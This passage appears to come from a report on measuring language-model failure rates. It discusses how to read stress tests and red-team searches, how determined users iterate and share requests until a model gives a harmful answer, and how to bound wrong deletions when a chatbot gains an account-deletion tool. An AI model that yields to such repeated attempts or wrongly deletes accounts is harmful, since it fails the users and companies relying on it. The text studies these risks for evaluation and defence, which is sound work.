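The failure rate in a stress test does not measure how often the model fails in deployment. In the oversampling example, the company could convert the first rate into the second because it had sampled the high-risk slice at random and knew that slice's share of traffic. When specialists invent the prompts, nobody knows what share of traffic such prompts make up, and they may differ from users' requests even on the same subject.

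A stress test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur's likelihood ratios show that its value as evidence depends on how much more often the test would find nothing on a safe model than on a dangerous one. Suppose testers would succeed 90% of the time against a model with a dangerous ability and 10% of the time against a model without it, perhaps because of false positives. If they fail, the result favours the conclusion that the model is safe by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. It would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure to favour a failure rate of 0.05% over 0.1% as strongly. If the testers would instead succeed 85% of the time against a safe model, their failure would favour safety by a factor of only 1.5.

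Estimating the first of these success rates requires a model known to have the ability. If the team has never tried its methods on such a model, nobody knows how often they would miss it. The whole search also counts as one trial, however many prompts the team writes, because it chooses each prompt in response to earlier results.

Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures may find one that is too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss a common one because the testers looked at the wrong kind of input. A rare failure still matters if it is severe and someone might deliberately try to cause it.

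### Users who search for failures

The prevalence estimates so far treat each kind of request as a fixed share of traffic. But someone who wants a harmful answer will keep changing the request until one works, and may then tell others what worked. This raises the share of requests on which the model is most likely to fail.

Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, and one in 10 million is of a kind that makes the model fail half the time. The model will fail on 50 of these requests a day. If people share one of them and 100,000 users a day start sending it, there will be 50,000 failures a day. Failures will have become a thousand times more common without any change to the model, and even a perfect sample of earlier traffic would not have predicted the increase.

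Past traffic also reflects the weaknesses of the old model. People who wanted something it reliably refused may have given up after one attempt, leaving few such requests in its logs. If the new model sometimes complies, they have a reason to return and try variations.

For deliberate misuse, a developer may therefore care more about the chance that a determined person succeeds than about the share of all responses that are harmful. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability f, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

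1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

A failure with a one in 1,000 chance per attempt has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 attempts. People who learn from their earlier attempts may cause the failure sooner. Jones and colleagues studied only people who don't adapt in this way and left the effect of adaptation to later work.

This objection is weaker for accidental failures. A customer who asks about a delivery isn't trying to make the chatbot invent a policy, so last month's requests are a reasonable guide to next month's. Developers can also respond to misuse by blocking accounts or changing safeguards, which may reduce successful attempts. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities after release, so that developers can notice a growing risk before the first serious failure.

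### New tools

Suppose the company lets its chatbot delete customer accounts. No old conversation tests this ability, so even 3 million conversations without a failure from before the change give no bound on how often the chatbot will delete the wrong account. Williams and colleagues accept that even oversampling can't solve this if the old conversations don't lead the model to use its new abilities.

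If the company first tries the tool with a few customers and sees no wrong deletions in n uses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If it then extends the tool to N further uses of the same kind, it should be prepared for up to 3N/n wrong deletions. If each stage has ten times as many uses as the one before, that means up to 30 wrong deletions in the next stage, even after a stage with none.

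A company that can restore deleted accounts may accept the risk that an AI tool deletes the wrong one. If a single wrong deletion would be a disaster, the company needs to test the tool on a copy of its systems, with prompts written to make that mistake likely.
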